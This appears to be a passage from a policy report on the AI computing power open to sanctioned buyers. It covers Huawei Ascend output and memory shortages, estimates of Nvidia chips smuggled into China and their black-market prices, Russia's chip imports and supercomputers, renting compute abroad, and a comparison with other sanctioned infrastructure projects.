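| Near the largest printable size, 800 mm² | 65 | 12% | 8 | $1,250 |

The 910C was Huawei's best accelerator of 2025, and the 950 is its main one for 2026. Each contains two dies. A 910C die is 1.7 times as large as a 950 die but costs 3.5 times as much in this example, which is probably why Huawei made the newer dies smaller.

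SMIC does not publish its yields. The Financial Times reported in February 2025 that the yield of Huawei's AI chips had reached nearly 40%, about double the figure a year earlier. If the 40% referred to single 910C dies, SMIC had about half as many defects as assumed in the table, and a 950 die would yield about 58% and cost about $120.

Either way, the silicon accounts for little of a 950's price. Its two dies would cost $400 at the table's yield, and Epoch AI assumes the better version of the chip sells for about $20,000. Low yield matters more because it wastes factory capacity, but SMIC seems to have enough of it. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make about 1.07 million 950s in 2026, which would take 43,000 wafers at 50 working dies per wafer. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, written in 2025, conservatively forecast that SMIC could process 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026.

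Huawei can't have all of that capacity, because SMIC also makes phone chips and supplies rival accelerator designers. One of them, Cambricon, was aiming for half a million units in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026*. Even so, Huawei's Ascend chips would need only about 6% of SMIC's capacity at the yields in the table.

### The shortage of fast memory

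An accelerator spends much of its time moving data in and out of memory, and its processors sit idle if the data arrives too slowly. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) reduces this problem because it places a stack of thin memory dies right beside the processor and connects the stack to it through thousands of tiny links. Stacking the dies is difficult, and the three foreign companies that make most HBM cannot sell it to China without an American licence.

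Chinese companies bought about 13 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory in the last months of 2024, before the export restriction on it took effect. Huawei also obtained about $500 million of processor wafers from TSMC through the company Sophgo. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* and Epoch AI agree that memory has now replaced processors as the main limit on output. The table below gives Epoch AI's estimates of output for 2026. The last column shows the results of applying its method to each type separately.

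| Accelerator | Units | Source of memory | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower, non-HBM memory, probably Chinese | 380,000 |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled | 340,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM | 40,000 |

The 950PR's slow memory suits the first stage of answering a request, when a model processes the prompt, but makes the chip a poor choice for training. That leaves about 500,000 H100-equivalents better suited to training, and three-quarters of those depend on foreign memory. Epoch AI expects the stockpile of foreign memory to run out in 2026. It estimates that Huawei's output would stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028 if Huawei had only Chinese HBM.

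However, CXMT is expanding quickly. SemiAnalysis expects it to devote 100,000 wafers a month to HBM by the end of 2028, up from 5,000 at the end of 2025. On optimistic assumptions about all of China's memory makers, Epoch AI calculates that Huawei could make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, at least 13 times its 2026 output. Huawei also plans to stack processor dies to compensate for SMIC's coarser lithography, but it does not plan to use this method in an Ascend chip until 2030.

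### Competing estimates of Ascend output

Estimates for 2025 mostly agree. The Decoder's *Huawei's AI chip production boom reportedly faces a critical shortage* cites SemiAnalysis figures of 507,000 Ascends in 2024 and a projected 805,000 in 2025. Epoch AI also estimates about 800,000 for 2025, but the two estimates are not fully independent because Epoch AI uses some of SemiAnalysis's data.

Estimates of Huawei's output differ more for 2026. Epoch AI estimates 1.5 million accelerators, in line with a Wall Street Journal report on Huawei's plans. Bloomberg's sources gave a maximum of 1.6 million dies, including stock Huawei already held, according to Gulf News' *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China*. That is enough for only 800,000 accelerators at two dies each. IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026* adds that 600,000 of them were to be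 910Cs.

Epoch AI's estimate is probably more accurate than Bloomberg's figures, which date from 2025, before Huawei began mass production of the 950. But it may still be too high, because *Malaysia weighs Huawei AI chips despite a US warning* (Stan, 2026) reported in September that the 950 line was still in limited production, which seems inconsistent with making more than a million units by December. If Huawei made only half the expected 950PRs, its total would fall from 880,000 H100-equivalents to about 690,000.

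Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia will make about 5.9 million accelerators in 2026, with the combined computing power of 23 million H100s. Huawei's output for the year is less than 4% of that computing power. At the average speed of Nvidia's 2026 products, the 256,000 accelerators in a gigawatt site equal about a million H100s, which is more than Huawei's output for the year.

### Speed, power and clusters

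Huawei's Ascend 950DT has about half the computing speed of Nvidia's H100, which began shipping in 2022. The B300, a current Nvidia accelerator, is almost seven times as fast as the 950DT at the lowest precision both support, according to Epoch AI, with 13.5 petaflops (thousand trillion calculations a second) compared with 2. The gap in memory speed is smaller, with 8 terabytes a second for the B300 and 4 for the 950DT. Epoch AI expects the gap in computing speed to reach about 17.5 times in 2027 as Nvidia moves to newer designs.

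Nvidia's advantage in computing speed per dollar depends on what Huawei charges. At $20,000 for a 950DT and $40,000 for a B300, a buyer gets 3.4 times as much speed per dollar from Nvidia. But Huawei's expected AI-chip revenue of $12 billion, divided among 1.5 million Ascends, is only $8,000 per chip. If a 950 cost that little, Nvidia's advantage would shrink to about 1.4 times. Electricity, cooling and buildings would still add to the cost of using slower chips.

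Huawei compensates for its weaker chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix 384 links 384 Ascend 910Cs across 16 racks, while Nvidia's standard Blackwell system links 72 accelerators in a single rack. SemiAnalysis estimated in 2025 that a CloudMatrix used about 560 kilowatts, nearly four times as much as the Nvidia system, for about 1.7 times the computing speed. At that power use per chip, enough 910Cs to match a million H100s would need about 1.8 gigawatts, not counting cooling. China has the power stations for this, but an operator that had to import its turbines would find the extra power expensive.

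Huawei planned to ship a system of 8,192 Ascend 950s in the last quarter of 2026. Each accelerator in a 72-chip Nvidia rack can exchange data with any other at full speed, but Epoch AI explains that distant chips in the larger Huawei system must share links that could become congested. Huawei has not published measurements of how much congestion slows the system.

*Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026* describes Ascends as the backbone of many training clusters in China. Huawei and the speech-recognition company iFlytek announced a cluster of about 10,000 Ascends in October 2023, and Huawei reported in 2025 that it had trained Pangu Ultra MoE, a model with 718 billion parameters, on about 6,000. These deployments are small compared with the biggest American sites, and there is little public evidence of a single Ascend cluster with hundreds of thousands of chips.

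Software is a further obstacle. Developers have spent almost two decades improving programs for CUDA, Nvidia's software platform, while Huawei's equivalent, CANN, dates from 2018. When the Chinese developer DeepSeek tried to train a model on Ascends, Huawei sent engineers to help, but they could not complete a training run, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips. Huawei's success with Pangu suggests that the hardware can train large models when Huawei's engineers write the software, so a foreign buyer would probably need their help too.

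### Chinese models are closer to the frontier than Chinese chips

Chinese developers have done much better than the gap in chips suggests. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, compared models that anyone can download with the best closed models available to the public. For each downloadable model, he found when a closed model had first reached the same score on an index of many tests. On 3 December 2026 the leading downloadable model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. Claude Fable 5.1, an American model, had reached its score 93 days earlier.

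Part of those three months is waiting time. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot published the model on 4 November, and customers had been able to use it online since 23 October (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). Only one closed model scored higher on a related index at that point. An American company could also have a much better model that it has not released.

The three-month gap doesn't measure what a developer could do with only Chinese chips, such as Huawei's Ascends. Moonshot reported that it trained an earlier model, Kimi K2, on Nvidia H800s, which the United States allowed into China until October 2023. Epoch AI finds that Chinese laboratories still choose Nvidia hardware when they can get it, whether they bought it before the controls, rent it abroad or obtain it through intermediaries.

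Good engineering also reduces the number of chips a developer needs. Interconnects' *Kimi K3 the open weights escalation* credits Moonshot with competing against Anthropic and OpenAI with far fewer resources. Some of the saving may come from training on the answers of stronger models, which Anthropic accused Moonshot of doing in February 2026. An operator that had to discover every method itself would need more computing power to reach the same score.

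Test scores also don't reflect the hardware needed to serve customers. A company that trains one excellent model may still lack the accelerators to run it for hundreds of millions of people. Kimi's record is still encouraging for an operator that wants a strong model for its own use, because it suggests that a cluster much smaller than those at the frontier could produce a model only months behind, as long as others continue to publish their methods. The operator could also download Kimi K3.1 Pro instead of training its own model.

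### Are there Ascends to spare for foreign buyers?

China does not have enough of Huawei's Ascend AI chips to meet its own demand. *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026) reports that Huawei admitted in September that supply could not keep up with demand, even as it brought forward the training version of its next accelerator by nine months. Chinese makers raised the prices of new AI chips by up to 50% in two months, according to *Китай в полтора раза поднял цены на чипы для ИИ за два месяца* (CNews, 2026), which attributes the increase to memory costs. Chinese customers also pay these prices, so the increase is not a premium for sanctioned buyers.

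Huawei is nevertheless looking for customers abroad. In June 2026 it was considering deployments in Latin America, according to *Huawei considering deploying Ascend AI chips in Latin America, cloud chief says* (Patrick, 2026). Malaysia has been weighing 910Cs for a $494 million national AI project, though it had signed nothing by September. Stan writes that Malaysia's would be the first foreign government to openly choose Chinese accelerators over American ones. *Малайзія розглядає чіпи Huawei для проєкту штучного інтелекту, попри попередження США* (Сизов, 2026) reports that Huawei was also bidding to build an AI data centre for Egypt's government, which prompted the Trump administration to prepare a rival offer.

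These are small projects. If Malaysia spent its whole budget on accelerators at $20,000 each, it would get about 25,000, less than 2% of Huawei's estimated output for 2026. Huawei is short of chips but can spare that many to enter a new market. To equip a gigawatt site, it would have to turn away most of its Chinese customers.

Russia's supercomputers run on outdated accelerators and the country cannot make advanced chips, according to a Reuters story relayed by Charter97's *Санкции оставили Россию без передовых чипов для развития ИИ* (2026). CNews' *Россия ищет замену Nvidia* describes Russian buyers comparing Chinese accelerators because they can't get enough chips. Vedomosti's *ПАКи с китайскими GPU могут выйти на российский рынок в 2027 году* (2026) reports that computer systems built around Chinese accelerators may go on sale in Russia in 2027, but that the industry does not expect them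 to replace Nvidia's on a large scale.

WireScreen's *The Malaysia–Hong Kong–Russia Chip Pipeline* found in November 2026 that some Chinese resellers are instead offering Russians restricted Nvidia chips. Russia is also courting Kazakhstan, whose president met Nvidia's chief executive a month before visiting a Moscow AI conference, according to AsiaOne's *Kazakhstan boosts AI co-operation with Russia* (2026). Both efforts suggest that Ascend chips are in short supply.

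No large sale of Ascends to Iran is known. Huawei has reason to be careful there, because its legal troubles in America began partly with accusations that it had hidden its business in Iran. Canada arrested its finance chief over those accusations in 2018. A private buyer would have even less to offer Beijing than Russia or Iran. Over the next two years or so, a favoured foreign state might plausibly get tens of thousands of Ascends. Sales of hundreds of thousands would probably have to wait until Chinese memory production has grown, towards the end of the decade.

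### American guidance on using Ascends

A foreign buyer also has to consider American law. On 13 May 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, warned about Chinese accelerators. Its *Guidance on Application of General Prohibition 10 (GP10)* (2025) argues that Chinese companies probably used American software to design the chips, or machines based on American technology to make them. If so, sending the designs to the factory and the finished chips back to the designer would have required American licences. General Prohibition 10 forbids anyone to knowingly buy, use, sell, finance, store or service goods involved in a licensing violation.

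The guidance names the Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D but covers any Chinese chip above a certain performance level, which appears to include the 950. Penalties include fines, prison and loss of the right to buy American goods. *U.S. Department of Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Export Control Rule*, from the law firm Crowell & Moring, advises that the guidance also applies to non-Americans and that none of the usual licence exceptions are available. A buyer may still obtain a chip solely to test what it can do.

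BIS originally announced that using Ascend chips "anywhere in the world" would break American rules. Export Compliance Daily's *China Threatens Legal Action on Firms Complying With US Guidance* (2025) reports that the agency soon removed those words from its press release but kept the guidance. China's commerce ministry replied that anyone who helped enforce the American measures could face legal action under Chinese law. A bank or data-centre company with business in both countries could therefore get into legal trouble whichever government it obeyed.

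The guidance would change little for a Russian state company already under full American sanctions. An unsanctioned private operator has more to lose, because ordering Ascends could give BIS grounds to penalise it, the bank that financed the purchase and the company that hosted the racks. Washington has not yet had to decide whether to punish a friendly government for using Ascends. If Malaysia used them without a penalty, other buyers' banks would have less reason to refuse, much as China's first purchase from Arctic LNG 2 tested the threat against buyers of the project's gas.

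## Restricted AI chips bought through intermediaries

Huawei has few accelerators to spare for foreigners, so an operator cut off from Nvidia would probably try to buy Nvidia's chips through intermediaries. Chinese companies have done this on a large scale since October 2022, when the United States restricted sales of advanced accelerators to China. Russia has bought far fewer chips this way. The Chinese purchases are the most direct evidence of how many chips intermediaries can supply, at what price and how reliably.

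Nvidia played down the trade in restricted chips for years. On 3 December 2026 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, conceded to a Senate committee that smugglers had probably taken its chips into China, according to The Hitavada's *Jensen Huang concedes Nvidia chips have been smuggled* (2026). He blamed a supply chain that was too complicated to track and denied that Nvidia had knowingly diverted any chips.

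### The known cases

The largest alleged scheme involves Supermicro, an American company that builds servers around Nvidia's chips. On 19 March 2026 federal agents arrested its co-founder, Yih-Shyan Liaw. Prosecutors accused him, the company's general manager in Taiwan and a contractor of diverting about $2.5 billion worth of servers to Chinese buyers through a company in Southeast Asia. They say the men deceived auditors with false paperwork and replica servers (The Next Web, *Nvidia B300 servers sell for $1 million in China*, 2026). Liaw and the contractor pleaded not guilty, and the Taiwan manager was still a fugitive in April. Prosecutors did not charge Supermicro.

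It is unclear how many of these servers reached China. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), a study of chip smuggling, notes that prosecutors gave a specific figure only for April and May 2025, when $510 million of servers reached China, but said that most of the others also went there. Epoch AI estimates that the full $2.5 billion would have bought about 80,000 accelerators, equivalent to 141,000 H100s.

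The evidence in the second-largest case is weaker. Megaspeed, a cloud-computing company in Singapore, imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware, containing at least 136,000 accelerators. Bloomberg reported that Nvidia counted the equivalent of only about 86,000 at the company's sites. The other 50,000 would amount to about 111,000 H100-equivalents. Some or all of them may have been in storage or at sites Nvidia did not visit, and Epoch AI considers it possible that none went to China. C4ADS, a Washington research group that investigates illicit trade, examined Megaspeed's complex ownership and found that its ultimate owners may have ties to China (C4ADS, 2026).

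C4ADS also searched Chinese government records and Asian trade data for smaller deals. It found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips for $1.7 million between July 2025 and January 2026. It also found 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. Together these come to about $15.1 million, less than 1% of the alleged Supermicro total. C4ADS considers its figures almost certainly too low because it counted only chips explicitly named in the documents.

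### From known cases to a total

Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had moved 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central figure is about a third of China's AI computing power at the time. The estimate includes only chips that physically entered the country.

Epoch AI combined two methods. One starts from diversion, the point at which chips leave the legal supply chain. Epoch AI added up the cases in indictments and news investigations from 2024 and 2025, which totaled about 282,000 H100-equivalents. It lowered this total because some allegations may be false or exaggerated, then raised it to account for undetected smuggling.

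The result depends mainly on what share of smuggling has come to light. Epoch AI's central assumption is 25%, with a range of 10% to 80%. A simplified version of the calculation assumes that three-quarters of the Supermicro servers and half of Megaspeed's missing chips reached China, and that the smaller cases are correct. The total is then about 190,000 H100-equivalents, or about 153,000 after the one-fifth reduction Epoch AI makes for inaccurate reporting.

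| Share of smuggling that came to light | Simplified total | Epoch AI's diversion estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 190,000 | 180,000 (low end) |
| 25% | 610,000 | 530,000 (median) |
| 10% | 1.5 million | 1.6 million (high end) |

Changing this assumption alone reproduces almost the whole range of totals, but there is little direct evidence for it. Epoch AI based the 25% partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. It argues that smuggling networks are easier to detect than single shipments because catching a repeat offender also exposes earlier deals. A note in the same study gives the top of the assumption's range as 60%, which would raise the lowest total in the simplified version to about 255,000.

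The other method starts from resale inside China, where selling these chips is legal. Epoch AI multiplied the number of sellers by the number of chips each might sell. For 2024, it estimated 38 to 150 sellers with roughly 200 to 12,000 chips each. For example, 75 sellers with 1,600 chips each would have sold 120,000. Epoch AI then added about a fifth for buyers who arranged their own imports. This method gave a median of 700,000 H100-equivalents through 2025, with a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million, which is even wider than the first method's. Several sellers may also have advertised the same stock.

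Epoch AI combined the methods by running thousands of random simulations of each and averaging the results. It gave more weight to the diversion method because the indictments contain actual quantities. Both distributions include a few very high outcomes, and averaging pulls the combined median up, so the median is close to the resale figure even though the resale method has less weight.

An earlier ChinaTalk estimate of 452,000 is well within Epoch AI's range. It adds less support than an independent estimate would, because both drew on the same 2024 model from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank.

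A one-gigawatt frontier cluster with current Nvidia chips has the computing power of about a million H100s. By the central estimate, all the chips smuggled into China in two years would provide only about two-thirds of that, and they went to many different buyers. If all the allegations about Supermicro are true, the largest known scheme delivered about a seventh of the computing power of such a cluster. The trade grew quickly, however, from about 159,000 H100-equivalents in 2024 to 480,000 in 2025. Much of that growth came from faster chips, since the number of chips rose by only two-thirds.

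### Black-market prices

The best price series is for servers with eight Nvidia B300 accelerators. Industry sources told Reuters, in a report carried by the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard, that such a server cost about 4 million yuan in China in late 2025 and 7 million in April 2026. By summer the price was more than 8 million, according to Financial Times reporting cited in Tom's Hardware's *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown*.

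The price premium depends on which American price is the baseline. Reuters' sources put that price at about $500,000 in late 2025 and $550,000 in April 2026, while the Financial Times put it at nearly $400,000. The table uses 7 yuan to the dollar, the rate implied by Reuters' figures, and assumes the American price stayed at $550,000 into the summer.

| Date | Price in China | In dollars | Premium over Reuters' US price | Premium over $400,000 |
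|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | 4m yuan | $0.57m | 14% | 43% |
| April 2026 | 7m yuan | $1.00m | 82% | 150% |
| Summer 2026 | Over 8m yuan | Over $1.14m | Over 108% | Over 186% |

Neither report explains why the American prices differ by $150,000. The Financial Times figure is for the DGX B300, Nvidia's own server, while Reuters' figure seems to cover B300 servers in general. Memory, networking and support contracts vary between servers, and a quoted retail price may be lower than what buyers pay during a shortage. Reuters' American price is probably the better baseline because the same sources gave the Chinese price at the same time. Measured against it, the premium in mid-2026 was roughly 80–110%.

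In late 2025, when smuggled chips were plentiful, Chinese buyers paid only a little more than American buyers. But large orders could be expensive even before the 2026 crackdown. Epoch AI lists one deal for about 2,000 chips at roughly double the manufacturer's price and another for 4,800 chips at about 28% above it.

Reuters' sources attributed the 2026 increase to the crackdown after the Supermicro arrest and to strong demand from Chinese AI companies. Tom's Hardware reports that prices for servers with Nvidia's older A100, launched in 2020, also rose, from about 200,000 yuan to as much as 600,000. An operator in another country would have to compete with Chinese buyers for many of the same diverted chips, so it would be unlikely to pay less.

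### Losing the supply partway through

A cluster builder needs deliveries to continue for months, and court records show that they can easily be stopped. Prosecutors allege that in October 2023 three men ordered 750 servers for $170 million, 600 of them with restricted chips, and planned to send them to China under the name of a buyer in Thailand. A company's compliance checks stopped the deal, and a second attempt to buy 500 servers also failed. *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* (Gerut, 2026) describes this case and another in Florida, where 400 A100s, the oldest chips in that case, reached China, but investigators stopped ten supercomputers with H100s and a separate batch of 50 H200s.

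These records can't be used to calculate a success rate, because Epoch AI left known failures out of its database and successful smugglers rarely end up in court.

American enforcement has usually come too late to recover chips. Gerut quotes a lawyer saying most investigations take years, and the Supermicro servers that prosecutors traced to China arrived almost a year before the arrests. A buyer's main risk is therefore losing future deliveries. After the arrests, Taiwan and Malaysia opened their own investigations, which closed other routes at the same time.

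An unfinished cluster is more useful than an unfinished gas plant. Iran LNG can't produce anything without its liquefaction unit, but a cluster with half its racks has about half its planned computing power. The operator might fill the other half later with whatever chips it could find, though it would then have to make different chip models work together.

### Russia's imports

The United States and the EU restricted exports of advanced chips to Russia after the 2022 invasion. In July 2023, Urusov predicted in *Vital Microchip Sanctions Will Hit Russian Computing Power Hard* that the computing power available to Russian companies and agencies would keep shrinking. A Russian team called Trusted Infrastructure was far more optimistic that year. Shilov reported in *Russia Plans to Use Banned Nvidia H100 GPUs* that the team had proposed up to ten supercomputers by 2030, each with 10,000 to 15,000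 H100s. He put the cost at about $6 billion.

Between April and August 2024, the Indian pharmaceutical company Shreya Life Sciences shipped 1,111 Dell servers to two Russian trading companies, according to a Bloomberg investigation summarised by TechSpot. Records show that 998 of them contained H100s. This model holds eight accelerators, so the shipments probably included about 8,000 H100s, almost enough for the smallest of the planned supercomputers. The exports were legal in India, which does not take part in the Western sanctions.

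The servers cost an average of $260,000 each. Epoch AI values the H100s in several of its Chinese cases at $25,000 each, or $200,000 for eight, which suggests a premium of about 30%. However, the Dell servers may have had more expensive memory or networking, and the Russian trading companies presumably added their own margin before reselling them.

Imports of AI servers through unofficial channels then fell from thousands in 2024 to dozens in 2026, and delivery times rose from two months to six, according to figures from the Russian company Kodik in CNews' *Российский бизнес ищет новые каналы поставок GPU-серверов* (2026). These are only one company's estimates, but the fall in imports fits with the tighter enforcement and higher prices in China.

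Customs records show only part of the total. According to TechSpot's *At least $108 million in Nvidia hardware has reached Russia* (2026), the Finnish broadcaster Yle found that more than 300 companies had sold Russia at least $108 million of Nvidia products since the invasion. The Dell servers alone were worth almost three times as much, so Yle's total evidently leaves them out. Most of the sellers appear only once in the records, which makes the network hard to shut down but also a poor way to buy thousands of matching servers.

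### The largest known Russian AI systems

No Russian machine on the scale of the 2023 plan is publicly known. The most powerful Russian machine disclosed by its owner is Chervonenkis, which the internet company Yandex built before the invasion. Shilov says it has 1,592 "nodes" with A100s, but 1,592 is most likely the number of accelerators.

| System | Accelerators | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
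| Each supercomputer in the 2023 plan | 10,000–15,000 H100s | 10,000–15,000 |
| Dell servers shipped in 2024 | About 8,000 H100s | 8,000 |
| Chervonenkis (Yandex) | 1,592 A100s | About 500 |
| MSU-270 (Moscow State University) | About 100 | About 100 |

The Dell servers together had about 16 times the computing power of Chervonenkis. Nobody has publicly traced them to a single cluster. Their owners may have spread them among many data centres, resold them or put them in a secret military or commercial system. Russia could therefore have much more computing power than it has disclosed. But even all 8,000 H100s in one place would have less than 1% of the computing power of a gigawatt site.

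MSU-270 is the best-documented Russian AI system with smuggled chips. Tom's Hardware's *Russian 400 AI PetaFLOPS Supercomputer for AI Comes Online* reports that it has around 100 accelerators, and about 100 H100s would provide the speed in the title. Journalists at the Russian science outlet T-invariant later found that its builders had used Nvidia chips from unofficial channels, according to The Insider's *Moscow State University’s new supercomputer, controlled by Putin’s daughter*. United24 Media reported that the chips came through a Chinese intermediary and that the machine was worth at least $37.4 million. That would be about $374,000 per accelerator, more than the price of a Dell server with eight accelerators. Either the total includes a great deal besides chips or someone overcharged the university, so it can't be used to calculate a premium on the chips.

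Other Russian research machines are also small. HSE, a Moscow university, upgraded its supercomputer to 3.5 petaflops in December 2025, which put it in tenth place in Russia. Roughly 50 to 100 H100s can match that speed in high-precision scientific calculations.

Tom's Hardware reports that the state bank Sberbank, which develops the GigaChat models, relies on a stockpile of Western accelerators and on Chinese ones. Its chief executive went to China in May 2026 to discuss buying the most advanced Chinese accelerators, but the talks were inconclusive, according to a source in a Reuters article carried by AsiaOne. Urusov was therefore wrong about 2024 but closer to the truth about 2026.

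Drone attacks made the shortage worse. In October 2026 Ukraine hit Yandex and Sberbank data centres that held about 11% of Russia's capacity, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia’s AI Ambitions Take a Hit With Ukrainian Data Center Strikes* (2026). The attacks put all three of Yandex's supercomputers out of service. Specialists interviewed for *Ukrainian strikes on Yandex’s data centers could set back Russia’s AI development* (2026), an article republished by Meduza, thought soot had probably entered the electronics because the sites cool their servers with outside air. Cleaning could take months, and replacing damaged Nvidia chips could take years.

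### Iran

None of these cases involves Iran. Gerut names it alongside China and Russia as a target of the export controls, but all the smuggling she describes was to the other two. Iran's Simorgh supercomputer, which the government unveiled in 2021, ran at about 0.56 petaflops, less than a sixth of the speed of HSE's machine today. That figure is old and describes a general-purpose computer, so it gives little evidence of which accelerators Iran may have bought since. For a state under Iran's level of sanctions, the Russian record is the nearest guide to scale and price, though Russia has more money and far more trade with China.

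### Repairs, spare parts and software

Nvidia told Reuters that it provides no service or support for diverted systems. This is a serious loss for a large cluster, because accelerators fail often. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on about 16,000 H100s in 2024, faults in the accelerators or their memory interrupted training 220 times in 54 days. If each interruption involved a different chip, about 9% of the chips would develop a fault in a year. Technicians can fix some faults on site, but an operator without a warranty would have to buy spares in advance, at black-market prices, or let the cluster shrink.

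Ordinary server parts are easier to get than restricted AI chips. The Insider's *Sovereign cyberpunk* describes how Russian companies assemble "domestic" servers from Intel and AMD processors, Taiwanese circuit boards and Korean drives, which often arrive through shell companies in Hong Kong. Russia received 35,000 servers of all kinds in 2024. But a Russian government order restricting component imports caused shortages of memory and other parts in 2026, and data centres were affected first, CNews reported in October.

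Software has been a smaller problem so far. Nvidia's drivers and main code libraries are publicly downloadable, and there is no well-known case of the company remotely disabling a diverted server. That could change, as The Next Web notes that Nvidia has built export-compliance features into its chips, although it is not publicly known how well they work. Congress has also considered a Chip Security Act, which would require that advanced chips can verify their location. If a future software update included such a check, the operator of a diverted cluster might have to keep using old software with known security flaws and poor support for new models.

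### Renting computing abroad

A developer can avoid most of these problems by leaving the chips in another country and using them over the internet. Epoch AI reported that, as of April 2026, American rules generally allowed Chinese customers to rent accelerators outside China, subject to sanctions screening and restrictions on certain uses. The provider keeps its warranty and handles repairs, and the customer doesn't have to finance the hardware.

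Rents also rise less than purchase prices during a crackdown. A B300 server in China rented for up to 190,000 yuan a month in spring 2026, or about $4.65 per accelerator per hour. A year's rent at that rate was about a third of the 7-million-yuan purchase price. The Financial Times found that rents inside China, once lower than American ones, now matched or exceeded them. The premium for renting a server is much smaller than for buying one, probably because the owners bought many of their chips when prices were lower. A customer allowed to rent outside China might pay no premium.

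After the drone attacks, President Putin signed a decree that lets Russian companies use data centres abroad with the security services' permission, AsiaOne reports. Russian companies spent almost 75 billion roubles (about $0.9 billion) on foreign IT services in the second quarter of 2026, nearly a third more than in the previous quarter, according to CNews. That total covers every kind of IT service, so rented accelerators may be only a small part of it.

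Kazakhstan is an obvious candidate for Russian companies to rent computing power in, because many of them already operate there. Freedom Holding, a Kazakh financial group, announced in October 2026 that it was ordering up to 300 B300 servers. They would have the computing power of about 5,500 H100s, eleven times that of Chervonenkis. But nothing suggests that Freedom plans to rent them to Russians. Its founder gave up his Russian citizenship in 2022 and cut his business ties with Russia, and a provider that broke the rules could lose its supply of chips.

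Renting suits a private body better than a sanctioned state, because an unlisted developer can pass the screening and pay ordinary prices, as long as its use of the chips is legal. If the developer were later listed, an American provider would have to cut it off, and a foreign one would probably do the same to protect its access to Nvidia. The developer could lose its rented chips in a day, whereas it could keep using accelerators it owned until they broke. A very large customer would also struggle to go unnoticed, because few providers have hundreds of thousands of accelerators to rent and they know who their biggest clients are.

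## Delay, extra cost and output across the cases

The trade in restricted chips provides good evidence on prices but very little on how a whole site would turn out. The older projects have fairly clear dates and output, but their costs are mostly secret. The table shows each project's total delay against the original plan, whatever the cause. It lists the ten projects roughly in order of output share, followed by the two cases about chips.

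| Project | What it lost | Who replaced it | Delay | Extra cost | Output share | Who paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persian Gulf Star refinery | Unknown; short of money from the start | Iranian contractors | About 7 years | Up to about 110% | 117% | Pension funds, Iranian state |
| Yamal LNG | Long-term Western loans | Chinese and Russian banks | None | Little sign of any | 100% | Owners, banks, Russian state |
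| Crimean power stations | Turbines, servicing | Siemens turbines diverted within Russia | About 1 year | Unknown | 100% in 2019, unknown since | Russian state company |
| Bushehr, first reactor | Builders, parts | Russia | About 10 years (Russian phase) | About 240%, very uncertain | 42% of the original two-reactor plan | Iranian state |
| South Pars gas phases | Foreign contractors | Iranian contractors | 65 months on average | About 23% on prices, 2011–13 | Unknown | Iranian state, bondholders |
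| Natanz enrichment plant | Parts, materials | Khan's network, then Iranian factories | Unknown | Unknown | About 18% in 2013, before the strikes | Iranian state |
| Arctic LNG 2 | Contractors, turbines, tankers, loans, buyers | Chinese yards and buyers, second-hand tankers | None to 2 years or more, by train | Unknown | 18% (2026 sales) | Novatek and partners |
| Akkuyu, first reactor | Payments, switchgear | Turkish gas payments, Chinese switchgear | About 39 months (expected) | 9–14% (official, whole plant) | 0% so far | Rosatom |
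| Nord Stream 2 | Pipe-laying ship, insurers | Russian ships | 20–21 months to finish laying | Unknown | 0% | Gazprom, five European companies |
| Iran LNG | Liquefaction unit | Nobody | No output yet | Unknown | 0% | Iranian state |
| Huawei's AI chips | TSMC's factories, fast memory | SMIC, stockpiles, smugglers | 3 years to a substitute phone chip | Unknown | Under 4% of Nvidia's 2026 computing power | Huawei, state chip fund |
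| Nvidia chips smuggled into China | Direct sales | Intermediaries | Unknown | 80–110% in mid-2026 | Unknown | Buyers |

Half of the extra-cost entries are unknown, and the others measure different things. The figures for South Pars and the Nvidia chips are price premiums, while those for Bushehr, Akkuyu and the refinery are cost overruns, which include waste and rework.

The 18% for Arctic LNG 2 understates its summer output. Lenta.ru's *Добыча газа на российском подсанкционном проекте взлетела* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that the project extracted 27 million cubic metres of gas a day in July and August 2026, twice its previous peak. That is enough for 6.5 to 7 million tonnes of LNG a year, about a third of design capacity.

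States or state-owned companies paid for most of these projects, but the main owner of Arctic LNG 2 is a private company, Novatek. Its share rose to 70% when its subsidiary NordLine took over TotalEnergies' stake, according to *TotalEnergies exits Arctic LNG 2 with 10% stake sale to NordLine* (Debbarma, 2026).

### How much more Russia pays for restricted goods

Trade statistics fill part of the gap in the cost record. Economists divide the value of shipments under a customs code by the number of items or their weight to get an average price. This average rises when sellers charge more, but also when buyers switch to a better model under the same code.

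*From Sanctions to Price Surges* (Korhonen and Simola, 2025), a study from the Bank of Finland's institute for emerging economies (BOFIT), found that prices of sanctioned goods that China exported to Russia rose 87% between 2021 and 2024, compared with 9% for a comparison group. Press accounts disagree about what that group was. *Despite their ‘no limits’ friendship, Russia is paying a nearly 90% markup* (Ma, 2025) describes it as sanctioned goods that Russia bought from other countries, while *China Hikes Prices on Dual-Use Goods Exports to Russia* (The Moscow Times, 2026) describes it as similar goods that China sold to other countries.

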